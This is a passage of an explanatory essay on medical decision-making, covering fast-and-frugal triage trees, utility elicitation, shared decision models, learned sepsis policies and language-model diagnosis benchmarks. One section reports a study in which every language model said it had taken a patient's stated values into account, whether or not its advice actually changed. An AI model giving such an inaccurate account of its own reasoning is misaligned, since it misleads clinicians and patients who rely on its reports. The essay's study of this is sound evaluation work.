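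The tree had an unfair advantage in this comparison. Green and Mehr built and scored it on the same 89 patients, while the chart came from several thousand patients in New England. There were also only 15 heart attacks, so a tree that misses 18% of heart attacks would still catch all of them about one time in 20.

The doctors had also improved by then. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997), Green and Mehr describe a trial in which they handed out the chart and withdrew it in alternate weeks. Having the chart made no difference, because the doctors had changed their habits months earlier, after a talk explaining it. They now matched its best accuracy whether or not they had it. They could hardly have memorised 50 probabilities, so learning which findings matter may have been enough. Their accuracy without the chart is better evidence for simple methods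 than the tree's score.

Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* lists it among studies in which trees did well, especially on new patients. Djulbegovic and Elqayam write that the tree beat a regression with 50 variables, but they seem to have mistaken the probabilities on the chart for variables.

Some evidence from practice supports a different short rule. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports that after an emergency department adopted the rule, doctors kept 36% of patients who had no major complications out of the heart monitoring beds, up from 21%. Of the patients who did have complications, 33 of 35 went to a monitored bed, compared with 8 of 9 before. Too few patients had complications to show whether safety changed.

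Wegwarth and colleagues also describe a tree for children with pneumonia. It recommends macrolide antibiotics only if the child is over three and has had a fever for more than two days. The tree correctly identified 72% of cases at high risk of the bacterium in question, compared with 75% for a scoring system based on regression. *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians* (Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller, 2026) describes newer trees that help with fetal monitoring and admission to intensive care.

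A tree still depends on a judgement about harm and benefit, which its designer makes in advance. In Michigan, the lowest-risk group that the tree sent to the unit had a 12% rate of heart attacks (2 in 17). Admitting this group is right only if admitting someone with a heart attack does at least 7.5 times as much good as admitting someone without one does harm. If the ratio were 4, the threshold for admission would be 20%, and the doctor should stop after the electrocardiogram.

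### Why ignoring information can help

Ten yes-or-no findings divide patients into 1,024 groups. With unlimited data, a doctor could look up the risk for each group, and no method using the same findings would do better. But with data on a few hundred patients, many groups will be empty and others will contain one or two people.

The Michigan data have such a group even with three findings. Two patients had a raised ST segment but neither of the other signs, and neither had a heart attack. A full table would therefore classify such patients as low-risk. The tree puts them with everyone else who had a raised ST segment, 39% of whom had heart attacks. If the true risk for this group were also 39%, two patients would both avoid a heart attack 37% of the time, so these two cases are very weak evidence that the risk is lower. A method that treats chance results like this as patterns is over-fitted,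 which means it describes past patients well but predicts new ones badly.

Woike and colleagues tested this on 11 sets of medical data, the largest with 768 cases. They compared the full table, nine ways of building a fast-and-frugal tree, and naive Bayes, which updates the probability of disease on every finding but doesn't account for how findings go together. They built each method on a random part of the data and scored it on the rest, repeating this 2,500 times. The trees had a better trade-off between missed cases and false alarms than the table in 74 of 99 comparisons, and a worse one in six.

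But naive Bayes classified the most patients correctly at every sample size. For ten findings it needs only 21 numbers, compared with 1,024 for the table, and it still uses all ten findings. The test is therefore stronger evidence for simplification than for stopping early.

Whether stopping early does any damage depends on how much more informative some findings are than others. The Michigan tree makes the same decisions as a score that gives 4 points for a raised ST segment, 2 for chest pain as the main complaint and 1 for any other sign, and admits patients with more than 2 points. Each finding outweighs all the later ones combined. If the findings really differ that much, the tree loses nothing by stopping early. Woike and colleagues describe simulated investment decisions in which a tree outperformed every competing method when some cues were much more informative than others, but did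 very badly when all were equally informative.

This is a form of ecological rationality that medical researchers can check. To do so, they need to know how much each finding adds, how many past patients they have data on, and whether future patients will resemble past ones. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that a chart fitted closely to patients in New England might do worse in Seattle, where a rule based on a few key findings has fewer parts that could fail. They also point out that a rule can use too little information.

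### The argument from crude measurement

Utilities may be even harder to determine than probabilities. In *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, Sengupta and Panda (2026), two dermatologists in India, base their case for simple rules on this difficulty. Their argument is theoretical, with five predictions but no data.

A patient can often say which of two outcomes is worse, but not by how much, and expected utility needs to know how much. What the patient feels also has to pass through what he says, what the doctor understands and what ends up in the record, with errors at each step that no amount of computing removes. If one option is truly better than another by Δ, and the error in the estimated difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of choosing the worse option is

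Φ(−Δ ÷ σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Suppose σ is 3 points of survival in the biopsy case, with a 20% chance of fungus. The doctors would then pick the wrong one of open biopsy and immediate amphotericin 46% of the time, because these differ by only 0.3 points. They would prefer no change to amphotericin, a mistake of 7.2 points, less than 1% of the time.

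Sengupta and Panda would therefore start by removing options that break a fixed limit, such as a drug the patient cannot afford, rather than by averaging. Next they would remove any option that is worse than another option under every plausible set of numbers. They would treat small differences as ties, and if several options remained, they would gather more information or ask the patient what matters most.

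This works well in the biopsy case. Open biopsy beats both no change and the published bronchoscopy plan at every probability of fungus from 20 to 35%. That leaves open biopsy and immediate amphotericin, which never differ by more than 0.3 points, and the patient can choose between surgery and a toxic drug. But sensitivity analysis had already identified the same two options, and nobody could have eliminated the others without solving the decision tree across the whole range. A robust rule of this kind can take more calculation than expected utility, so it is not necessarily simpler.

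Tiny differences can also decide which option a worst-case rule selects. One version selects the option with the best expected survival under the least favourable probability, here 35%, which is amphotericin by 53.1 to 52.8. Another selects the option that can fall least far behind the best one, which is open biopsy, at most 0.29 points behind compared with 0.30 for amphotericin.

Sengupta and Panda are right that small errors often reverse a close decision, but the reversals happen mostly where they do little damage. The average loss from choosing wrongly is the size of the mistake times its probability:

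Δ × Φ(−Δ ÷ σ)

With σ at 3 points, the loss is 0.14 points for the close pair and 0.06 for the distant one. It peaks at only 0.5 points, when the options are about 2.3 points apart. This assumes that the errors are unbiased. Sengupta and Panda note that clinical errors are often biased, for instance because doctors order tests mainly for patients they are worried about, and then the loss could be much larger.

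The paper's example is a man with severe psoriasis, a history of alcoholism and little money. A program that adds up points for each drug might recommend one he cannot afford, because it scores so well on everything else. A decision tree would not make that mistake if the analyst recorded that a man who cannot buy a drug gets no benefit from it. The paper's alternative is to grade each drug's risk as low, moderate or high and drop any drug with a worse grade than another, but then a drug that barely works can eliminate one that works very well.

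Sengupta and Panda acknowledge that such rules can be too cautious if the range of plausible numbers is too wide.

### What a simple rule leaves out

A general weakness of rules that stop early, such as the psoriasis rule, is that later facts cannot outweigh earlier ones. In Michigan, a patient without a raised ST segment whose main complaint was not chest pain went to an ordinary bed, whatever other warning signs he had. The lung specialists' rule missed infections for the same reason.

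Most short rules also have the doctor judge a step by its immediate effect. In the invented two-year example, a doctor following such a rule will choose the relief drug, which leaves the patient 4.8 points worse off over the whole treatment. The tests of thresholds and trees described above reveal little about this problem, because they all concern a single decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that studying repeated decisions would take a different model and experiment.

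A doctor can also guard against bad numbers without giving up calculation. Analysts can solve the tree thousands of times, drawing every input at random from its plausible range each time, and count how often the best option changes. They can also work out what better information would be worth. Suppose the chance of fungus is equally likely to be 20% or 35%. Either of the top two options then gives an average survival of about 54.2%. Learning the true figure first would let the doctor pick the better option in each case, but would raise average survival by only 0.14 percentage points, so delaying treatment for long to find out would make no sense.

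### When to use which

A short rule works better than calculation when there are few past patients to learn from, when a few findings carry most of the information, when patients and practice keep changing, or when there is no time to calculate. Calculation works better when good trials supply the probabilities, many findings matter about equally, and the doctors have a day to think.

The value of careful calculation also depends on how much the options differ. If they are nearly equal, the choice makes little difference on average, and the patient's preferences can settle it. If one is far better, a rough estimate is usually enough to identify it. Careful calculation is most useful between these extremes, where a mistake is likely and serious.

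Treatment in stages is difficult for both methods because each added stage spreads the calculation's data more thinly and gives a short-sighted rule another chance to go wrong. Simple rules are safest here when a wrong step does little harm and can be seen quickly, as was the case for the simulated runner.

Otherwise, someone can often do the calculation once and give the doctor only the result. A doctor could easily remember the best strategy in the two-year example, but would not have found it by comparing how patients feel in the first year.

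## Putting the patient's preferences into the calculation

Calculations and good simple rules both depend on someone's judgement of how good or bad the outcomes are. In the biopsy case, Kuipers and colleagues counted only the patient's chance of survival and left out the burdens of chest surgery and of weeks in hospital on amphotericin.

He may be willing to accept a slightly lower chance of survival to avoid one of these burdens. An analyst can then deduct that many points whenever an option leads to it. If the chance of a fungus is 20%, open biopsy always involves the operation and leads to the drug in about 20% of cases. Immediate treatment always involves the drug. Bronchoscopic biopsy leads to an operation in 6% of cases and to the drug in 15%. The adjusted scores are:

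| What the patient would give up | Open biopsy | Amphotericin now | Bronchoscopic biopsy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 55.5 | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| 1 point to avoid the operation | 54.5 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| 1 point to avoid the drug | 55.3 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| 2 points to avoid each | 53.1 | 53.2 | 53.8 |

These four patients have the same illness and the same probabilities, but three different options are best for them. Open biopsy leads immediate treatment by only 0.3 points of survival, so a man who minds the operation but not the drug should choose immediate treatment if he would give up more than that to avoid surgery. The patient in the last row should have the bronchoscopic biopsy that the three specialists chose.

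Real patients differ in this way too. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer. Surgery could improve their five-year survival but carried a risk of immediate death, which they disliked so much that radiation seemed the better plan for several of them. With cancer of the larynx, radiation preserves the voice, but fewer patients survive than with surgery. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) questioned 12 firefighters and 25 executives, all healthy, and calculated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

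### Measuring a utility

Amphotericin can destroy the kidneys, so a fuller tree for the biopsy patient would include survival on dialysis. That outcome needs a utility between 0 for death and 1 for full health. One way to get it is the standard gamble, which comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. With invented answers, it works like this:

1. The interviewer asks the patient to imagine ten more years on dialysis.
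2. He can have those years for certain, or take an imaginary treatment that gives him ten years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills him immediately.
3. At p = 95% he takes the treatment, and at 40% he refuses it. The interviewer keeps narrowing the gap.
4. At 70% he cannot choose between them. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so dialysis must have a utility of 0.7 as well.

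The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a blistering skin disease, used the standard version. Interviewers asked people to choose between ten years in a described state of health and t years in full health, and varied t until the two seemed equally good. Someone who considers ten years on dialysis as good as six healthy years gives dialysis a utility of 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

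To calculate quality-adjusted life years, analysts multiply the time in each state by its utility and add the results. Three years in full health followed by five on dialysis, with a utility of 0.6, come to 3 + 5 × 0.6 = 6 quality-adjusted life years, the same as six years in full health. A decision tree can then have these totals at the ends of its branches instead of chances of survival.

The sum assumes that a year in a given state is worth the same however long the state lasts. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* calls this assumption the main drawback of the time trade-off. A patient might tolerate a year of dialysis while waiting for a transplant but find ten years unbearable, or he might get used to it.

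### How much the answers differ

Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, collected 993 utilities from 164 articles. Besides the two methods above, they included the rating scale, on which people simply mark a point on a line from death to perfect health. The rating scale usually gave the lowest figures and the standard gamble the highest. Some of the averages were:

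| State of health | Who answered | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate angina | Healthy volunteers | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Asthma with breathlessness | Patients with asthma | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Paralysis of one side after a stroke | Patients with other diseases | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Dialysis for kidney failure | Patients with kidney failure | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

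Differences of this size can change a decision. Suppose an operation would cure moderate angina but might kill the patient. If a cure is worth 1 and living with angina 0.72, the patient should accept up to a 28% risk of death. The limit is 17% with the time trade-off figure and 10% with the standard gamble. The three methods give similar values for dialysis, but possibly by chance, since the averages combine different studies. Time trade-off figures for dialysis ranged from 0.39 in one group of patients to 0.81 in another.

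Attitudes to risk and time explain part of the disagreement. People who hate taking risks with their lives will refuse the standard gamble until a cure is almost certain, which raises the measured utility. The time trade-off gives too low a utility for people who care less about later years. Suppose a patient's true utility for dialysis is 0.6, but he values each year 10% less than the one before. He is more willing to give up the last years of his life, so he will accept 4.7 healthy years in exchange for ten on dialysis, and his measured utility will be 0.47.

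In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured such tendencies and corrected for people's stronger reaction to losses than to gains, their distorted treatment of probabilities and the changing value they place on extra years. After the corrections, the two methods no longer differed significantly for any of the study's three health states.

That is encouraging, but two methods can agree on a number that the patient would not accept. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, people could review and change their utilities. The utilities they confirmed were generally higher than the researchers' corrected ones, and it is unclear which better represents what people think.

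Utilities also depend on whom the interviewer asks. Morimoto and Fukui found that people who have a disease assign it a significantly higher utility than healthy people or patients with other diseases do. In one study of breast cancer, the patients gave the highest values and healthy medical staff the lowest. A doctor who estimates a patient's utility by imagining the illness may therefore set it too low.

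Wording affects choices even when the facts are identical. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery considerably more attractive when the researchers described the results as chances of living instead of chances of dying. Surgery was also more attractive when people knew which treatment was which, and when they saw life expectancies instead of probabilities of survival. According to *Puzzle*, a teaching page on a statistics website, 84% of the doctors chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survive the first month, and 50% chose it when told that 10% die in that month.

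An analyst cannot simply subtract this effect, because its direction varies. In the classic experiments on framing, people avoid risks when outcomes are described as gains and take risks when they are described as losses. Here, the wording about survival made people more willing to take the immediate risk. *Numbers do not add up* notes this reversal and reports that framing works in the usual direction in other medical settings, such as ratings of drugs.

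### Asking about regret

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, object that the standard gamble and the time trade-off take too long, are hard to understand and can give biased results. A single rating scale is easier, but it doesn't ask people to trade one thing against another. They propose two scales, each running from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret a person could feel). The doctor uses the first to rate how much he would regret failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need, and the second to rate how much he would regret giving one that the patient did not need.

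If the answers are 60 and 30, failing to treat is twice as bad as treating needlessly, and the threshold probability is 30 ÷ (30 + 60), or 33%. The questions cover the treatment as a whole, so nobody has to list side effects and weigh them separately. Tsalatsanis and colleagues think this overall judgement draws on both intuition and deliberation. They also prove that their formulas for comparing strategies are identical to earlier ones based on expected utility, so only their way of asking about preferences is new.

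The method works only if the ratio of the two answers reflects how much worse one error is than the other. A doctor who uses the upper part of every scale might answer 90 and 60, the same distance apart, and get a threshold of 40%. Accurate ratings are even harder to give when the two errors are very unequal. In the biopsy case, missing a fungus loses 44 points of survival and giving the drug needlessly loses 2, so someone who rates the first error at 100 should rate the second at about 4.5. Rating it at 10 instead raises the threshold from 4% to 9%. A patient with a negative bronchoscopic biopsy still has a 6.7% chance of fungus, so that small difference in rating would keep the patient from getting the drug.

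Tsalatsanis and colleagues note that patients and relatives can feel regret too, but assume for the rest of the paper that the doctor decides. The patient could answer the same two questions and might give quite different answers, because a doctor may most regret harm he himself caused.

### Whether there is a preference to find

All these methods assume that the patient has a preference and that the interviewer's job is to measure it. In 1955, Herbert Simon gave two reasons to doubt this. One was that people generally have no weights for comparing values that lack a common measure, so a standard gamble may have no such weights to reveal.

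Simon's other reason was that experience changes what people want. This is a particular problem for treatment in stages, because folding back uses this year's utilities to choose next year's treatment. In the invented two-year example, suppose a patient starts the slow drug and finds its side effects 20 points a year worse than he had imagined. The original plan was to continue the drug if his disease became mild, but continuing would now be worth only 96 points in that case, compared with 110 for the relief drug, so he should switch. If he had known in advance how bad the side effects would be, he should have started with the relief drug, which was worth 109.6 points over the two years, compared with 92 for starting with the slow drug.

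Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. In one experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The first had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The second had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. People chose the two about equally often, but when they named a selling price for each, 88% asked more for the second. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% still put a higher price on the second.

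Some economists repeated such experiments hoping to make the reversals disappear, and mostly failed. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they set a price, and on the chance of winning when they choose. Something similar could happen in medicine, because patients answer the standard gamble with a probability and the time trade-off with a number of years.

Both casino bets win 9 chips on average, so a person's preference would be weakest here. Reversals eventually disappeared in markets where people repeatedly made the same kind of choice, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency, but a patient deciding on a lung biopsy gets no such practice.

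Preferences that form during a decision may also be short-lived. Simon (2008), a different researcher from Herbert Simon, found that people's preferences shifted as they made up their minds and then returned to where they had started. The return took no more than a week in one experiment and no more than 15 minutes in another. A patient who agreed to a three-stage plan may therefore judge the second stage differently when it arrives. But the result also suggests that people have fairly stable preferences to return to.

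The evidence against stable preferences is strongest for precise trade-offs, such as how many months of life a patient would give up to avoid dialysis. The number a patient gives depends on how and when someone asks. Almost all patients know without an interview that they prefer full health to dialysis, and they will probably give the same answer next week.

### When a range is enough

A decision often doesn't require a precise number. Even the classical theory, as Simon described it, could start from "a definite range of pay-offs". If the same option is best throughout the range that a patient finds plausible, the doctor can stop asking for a more exact figure.

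The two-year example assumed that a first year on the slow drug is worth 30 points. If everything else is unchanged, the slow drug remains the better first step as long as that year is worth more than 25.2 points. A patient who can only place the value somewhere between 27 and 40 has therefore been precise enough to settle which drug to try first.

Tsalatsanis and colleagues apply the same idea to thresholds. They would compare a patient's or doctor's own threshold with the results only if no single strategy is best at every reasonable threshold. For the Michigan coronary patients, the three-question tree is better than stopping after the electrocardiogram only if the threshold is below about 12%. If every reasonable threshold is below that, the hospital can adopt the three-question tree without measuring anyone's regret. If some doctors or patients have a threshold of 5% and others 33%,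 the hospital has to ask about each person's regret to find their threshold.

In the biopsy case, ranges settle only part of the decision. Immediate treatment is better than no change for anyone who would give up less than 7.2 points of survival to avoid the drug, probably most patients. But as the first table shows, a difference of a point or two in how much the patient dreads each burden changes which of the other options is best. The doctor can describe these options and ask which the patient would prefer. This requires only a ranking, which Sengupta and Panda consider more reliable than a number.

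### Shared decisions between fallible people

Asking the patient has its own risks if he misunderstands the options or the doctor misjudges his prospects. In *Shared Decision Making Under Bounded Rationality*, Tuncalp, Ibrahim and colleagues built a mathematical model of this with two treatments, A and B, and two outcomes, such as survival and quality of life. A is better on average for one outcome and B for the other. There are two types of patient, who weigh the outcomes differently, and B is better for the average patient.

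The doctor sees an imperfect signal of how each patient will respond and may give it too much weight. Patients who choose for themselves make random errors in comparing the treatments. The model compares four arrangements:

- Standard care: everyone gets B.
- Personalised prediction: the doctor predicts each patient's outcomes and chooses, using average preferences.
- Patient choice: the patient chooses after hearing the average outcomes.
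- Both: the patient chooses after hearing the personal prediction.

If nobody makes errors, the last arrangement is at least as good as any other. With errors, personalising can do harm. Let D be B's average lead, s the standard deviation of the difference between the treatments from patient to patient, as far as the signal can correctly reveal it, and a the doctor's weight on the signal, where 1 is correct. Compared with standard care, personalised prediction gains

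s × φ(D ÷ (a × s)) − D × Φ(−D ÷ (a × s))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ, as before, the share of it below a value. If B leads by 10 points, the average gain per patient is:

| Difference between patients (s) | Doctor weighs the signal correctly | Doctor gives it double weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 points | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| 5 points | +0.04 | −0.38 |
| 10 points | +0.83 | +0.44 |

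An overconfident doctor does the most harm in the middle row, where patients differ moderately. He seldom switches from B to A when patients hardly differ, even though he overrates the signal, but when patients differ a lot he switches more often and many of those switches are right.

Patient choice helps most when the two types of patient want clearly different things. If a treatment is 10 points better for a patient and his errors have a standard deviation of 5, he chooses it 98% of the time. But if B is better for both types by only 2 points, the same errors lead 34% of patients to choose A, and the average patient loses 0.7 points compared with standard care.

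The two kinds of error also interact. When patients have strong preferences, adding a personal prediction to patient choice helps less and can make things worse. In some of these cases, the doctor should give the signal less weight than is statistically correct, because the patient's errors already add noise to the choice. When preferences are weak, the interaction makes personal predictions more valuable.

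The model contains no patient data and covers a single decision. It also favors standard care by assuming that whoever set the standard correctly identified the best treatment for the average patient. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, use clinical decisions to argue that researchers should treat the planner as boundedly rational too. A guideline committee that misjudges B's average advantage makes the same mistake for every patient.

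### Telling a language model what the patient wants

In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 3*, the health economists Bundorf and Polyakova (2024) separate prediction from preferences and expect artificial intelligence to help more with prediction. A program could recommend whatever satisfied similar patients, but this assumes that those patients chose well. It could instead give expert advice, but this imposes the experts' preferences on the patient. Many patients also lack well-formed preferences about treatment, and doctors help them form these preferences.

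Doctors can also put a patient's preferences into the calculation by typing them into a language model. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how much difference this makes by giving four models two cases drawn from American care records, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preferences and 12 with an added sentence from the patient, such as a wish for the safest option even if it might help less. These sentences covered both sides of six issues, including risk, cost, and quality versus length of life. The models gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Each model ran once on each version, for a total of 104 trials.

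| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average change after a stated preference | Changes in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

The largest possible change is 4 points, so the models moved by 13 to 27% of the maximum. (Basu's text also gives 3 to 7%, which contradicts his index.) Statements about risk had the largest effect, about 1.2 points, and statements about how much the patient wanted to take part in the decision had the smallest, about 0.4. In every readable response, all four models reported acknowledging the patient's values. Without any stated preference, the most and least aggressive models were 1.5 points apart, so the choice of model could matter more than what the patient wanted.

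Basu also tried six variations of the instructions on GPT-5.2, none of which made a statistically significant difference. Asking the model to score each treatment against the patient's values in a table, or to state its own default values, raised the share of changes in the expected direction from four in eight to five in eight. Asking it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average change.

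It is hard to tell from these results whether the models changed their recommendations too little. Nobody established the right recommendation for each version, and if one treatment is best across a wide range of preferences, a good adviser should keep recommending it. Four of the 12 statements concerned matters such as how complicated the treatment is, which need not affect how aggressive it should be. The ratings were also the models' own, and newer models have since replaced all four. Changes in the wrong direction are more worrying than small changes, because a patient who asks for safer treatment should at least not get a riskier recommendation. A doctor can check for this by running the same case with and without the patient's statement and comparing the recommendations. The comparison is needed because every model reported taking the statement into account, whether or not its advice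 changed.

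## Handing the calculation to a computer

Simon wrote in 1976 that computers have been important because they "enlarge a little bit the realm" of problems that people have the computing power to handle. The gain is small because some problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, quickly become too hard even for computers as they get bigger. Simon claimed only that the production plans calculated from his simplified factory model were better than what the managers would have chosen without it.

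We can judge medical computational aids by the same standard. A computational aid is any program that handles part of a decision for a person, from a solved decision tree to a language model. Patients should do better with the aid than without it, but it doesn't need to find the best possible treatment. An aid can fail to meet this standard even if its arithmetic is perfect.

### Which parts to delegate

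Someone facing the biopsy decision has to list the options, estimate probabilities, state preferences, combine all this into a recommendation, and check whether the model fits the patient. People are limited in all five tasks, but not always for the same reason.

Combining the inputs of a decision tree is the step best suited to a computer. Once people have settled the tree and its inputs, working out the recommendation takes only arithmetic, not medical judgement. Doctors find this step hard because it overloads working memory, a limit that programs don't share. Mistakes are also easy to catch because anyone can rerun the calculation.

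Listing options is a search, and people tend to stop searching early. Even an unreliable aid can help by suggesting options a doctor would have missed, since the doctor can dismiss an absurd suggestion in seconds. But the lung specialists rejected immediate amphotericin even after the interviewer raised it, so a longer list is of little use unless someone also evaluates the options. Language models also have trouble listing possibilities. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, in which models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. If a disease is missing from that list, the decision tree will have no branch for it.

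The main limit on estimating probabilities is information. A faster computer would not have helped the doctors determine whether the chance of fungus was 20% or 35%. But a program can update a probability after a test result. Few people could work out in their heads that a negative bronchoscopic biopsy lowers a 20% chance to 6.7%.

Preferences have to come from the patient, since which option is better depends partly on them. A program can save the patient effort by working out which preferences could change the decision.

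A program can confirm that the probabilities at each fork add up to 1, but a person has to compare the tree with the patient. The 20% figure was probably too low for him, and no calculation inside the tree would have revealed that.

Cheap computing has not been enough to bring decision analysis to the bedside, presumably because somebody still has to build each decision tree and find the numbers for it. Language models are interesting mainly because they might speed up those tasks. In 1976, Simon thought that human thinking still beat the best programs on many ill-structured problems, and interpreting a patient's story told in ordinary words is a good example of such a problem.

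### Three kinds of aid

| Aid | Inputs | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree or Markov model | Options, probabilities and utilities from people | Folding back | The best strategy and the value of each alternative | A missing option or a wrong number |
| Policy learned from records | Past patients' conditions, treatments and outcomes, plus a score for each outcome | A search for the treatments with the highest expected score | A treatment for each condition | Mistaking the reasons for a treatment for its effects |
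| Language model | A description of the case in words | Prediction of text, with no fixed decision rule | Advice in words | A hidden trade-off that shifts with the wording |

Mistakes are easiest to find in a tree, because every assumption is written down. The other two kinds need much less work from the doctor, but their assumptions are harder to inspect.

### Learning from patient records

In this field, a "policy" usually means a strategy that assigns a treatment to each condition a patient may be in. The best-known learned policy is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommended doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers sorted intensive care records into 750 states and calculated which of 25 dose combinations gave the best expected survival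 in each. In records from other hospitals, deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the program recommended.

Critics, including Russell Jeter and colleagues in 2019, doubted that such comparisons could show that the program's doses were better. The difficulty is that doctors do not hand out doses at random. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, sets out the standard correction. To estimate how well a new policy would have done, an analyst takes the average over past patients of

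(probability that the new policy gives the treatment this patient got ÷ probability that the doctors gave it) × utility

An invented example with 2,000 patients shows what this does. Half have mild disease and half severe, and a high dose helps both groups.

| Disease | Dose | Patients | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | Low | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Mild | High | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| Severe | Low | 200 | 80 (40%) |
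| Severe | High | 800 | 240 (30%) |

Of the patients on the high dose, 25.6% died, compared with 16% of those on the low dose. The high dose looks dangerous because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. To estimate what would happen if everyone got it, the analyst counts each mild patient on the high dose five times, because only one in five mild patients got it, and each severe patient on it 1.25 times. That gives 80 + 300 = 380 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 19%. The same method gives 25% for the low dose, so the high dose saves lives.

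The correction works only if the records include severity. If they don't, the analyst sees that half of all patients got each dose, counts everyone twice, and gets the same 25.6% against 16% as before. Weisenthal points out that the data alone cannot show whether such a factor is missing. For example, a doctor may raise a dose because the patient looks grey but not record the reason.

Treatment in stages adds a second problem, because the weights multiply across decisions. Suppose doctors agree with the new policy 40% of the time at each decision, independently of what came before. After ten decisions, only about 1 patient in 9,500 would have received treatment that matched the policy throughout. A database of 20,000 patients would contain about two such patients, and the estimate would depend on whether they lived.

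Researchers have kept using the approach, sometimes on narrower questions. In 2025 Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that patients with septic shock died less often if their doctors had happened to start the drug vasopressin when a learned rule would have recommended it. A single drug involves fewer possible treatments than the AI Clinician's 25 combinations, so matches are less rare, but the study again compared past records. A randomised trial avoids the first problem because the researchers set the doctors' probabilities themselves, usually at 50%.

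A program could also copy what doctors do. Weisenthal objects that copying takes no account of how the patients fared. If all the doctors in a region prescribe statins by looking only at cholesterol, the program will too, even if it has records of every heart attack. A program that copied the three lung specialists would choose bronchoscopy. Weisenthal also describes a compromise, which maximises expected utility minus a penalty for departing from usual practice. The penalty keeps the program away from treatments that doctors have seldom tried, where the records are least informative, but someone has to decide how large it should be.

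### Diagnosis one test at a time

Language models are also trained partly by imitating human text, and some of their strongest medical results are in diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case lacks a requested result, this model makes up one that fits the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the diagnosis.

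Every case also has a bill. A run of questions counts as a visit and costs $300. A language model translated each test order into standard US billing codes, which the researchers matched to a large health system's 2023 price list. This worked for over 98% of tests, and a model estimated the prices of the rest.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests that would best separate them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, which in the Brazilian hospital only patients and colleagues had supplied. The fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. The 2025 results, with the OpenAI model o3, were:

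| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The last two rows show why accuracy and cost are not enough to choose a strategy. The more accurate setting costs $4,787 more per case and gets 5.6 more cases right per hundred, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That is worth paying if the disease is curable, but not if the diagnosis wouldn't change treatment. The benchmark doesn't include the value of a correct diagnosis.

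*Science* published the study in October 2026 with newer results. In the South Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 박 (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On data from US emergency admissions, the program scored 80% and physicians 47%. On the benchmark's web page, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues also describe cases from de-identified hospital records, which are closer in form to ordinary discharge summaries than to journal articles.

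The gap on the journal cases partly reflects who took part, because hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, as 박 notes, citing the website TechCrunch. The emergency cases are more relevant to everyday practice. Physicians did much better on them but still trailed the program by a wide margin. This is strong evidence that a program can choose a sequence of questions and tests well.

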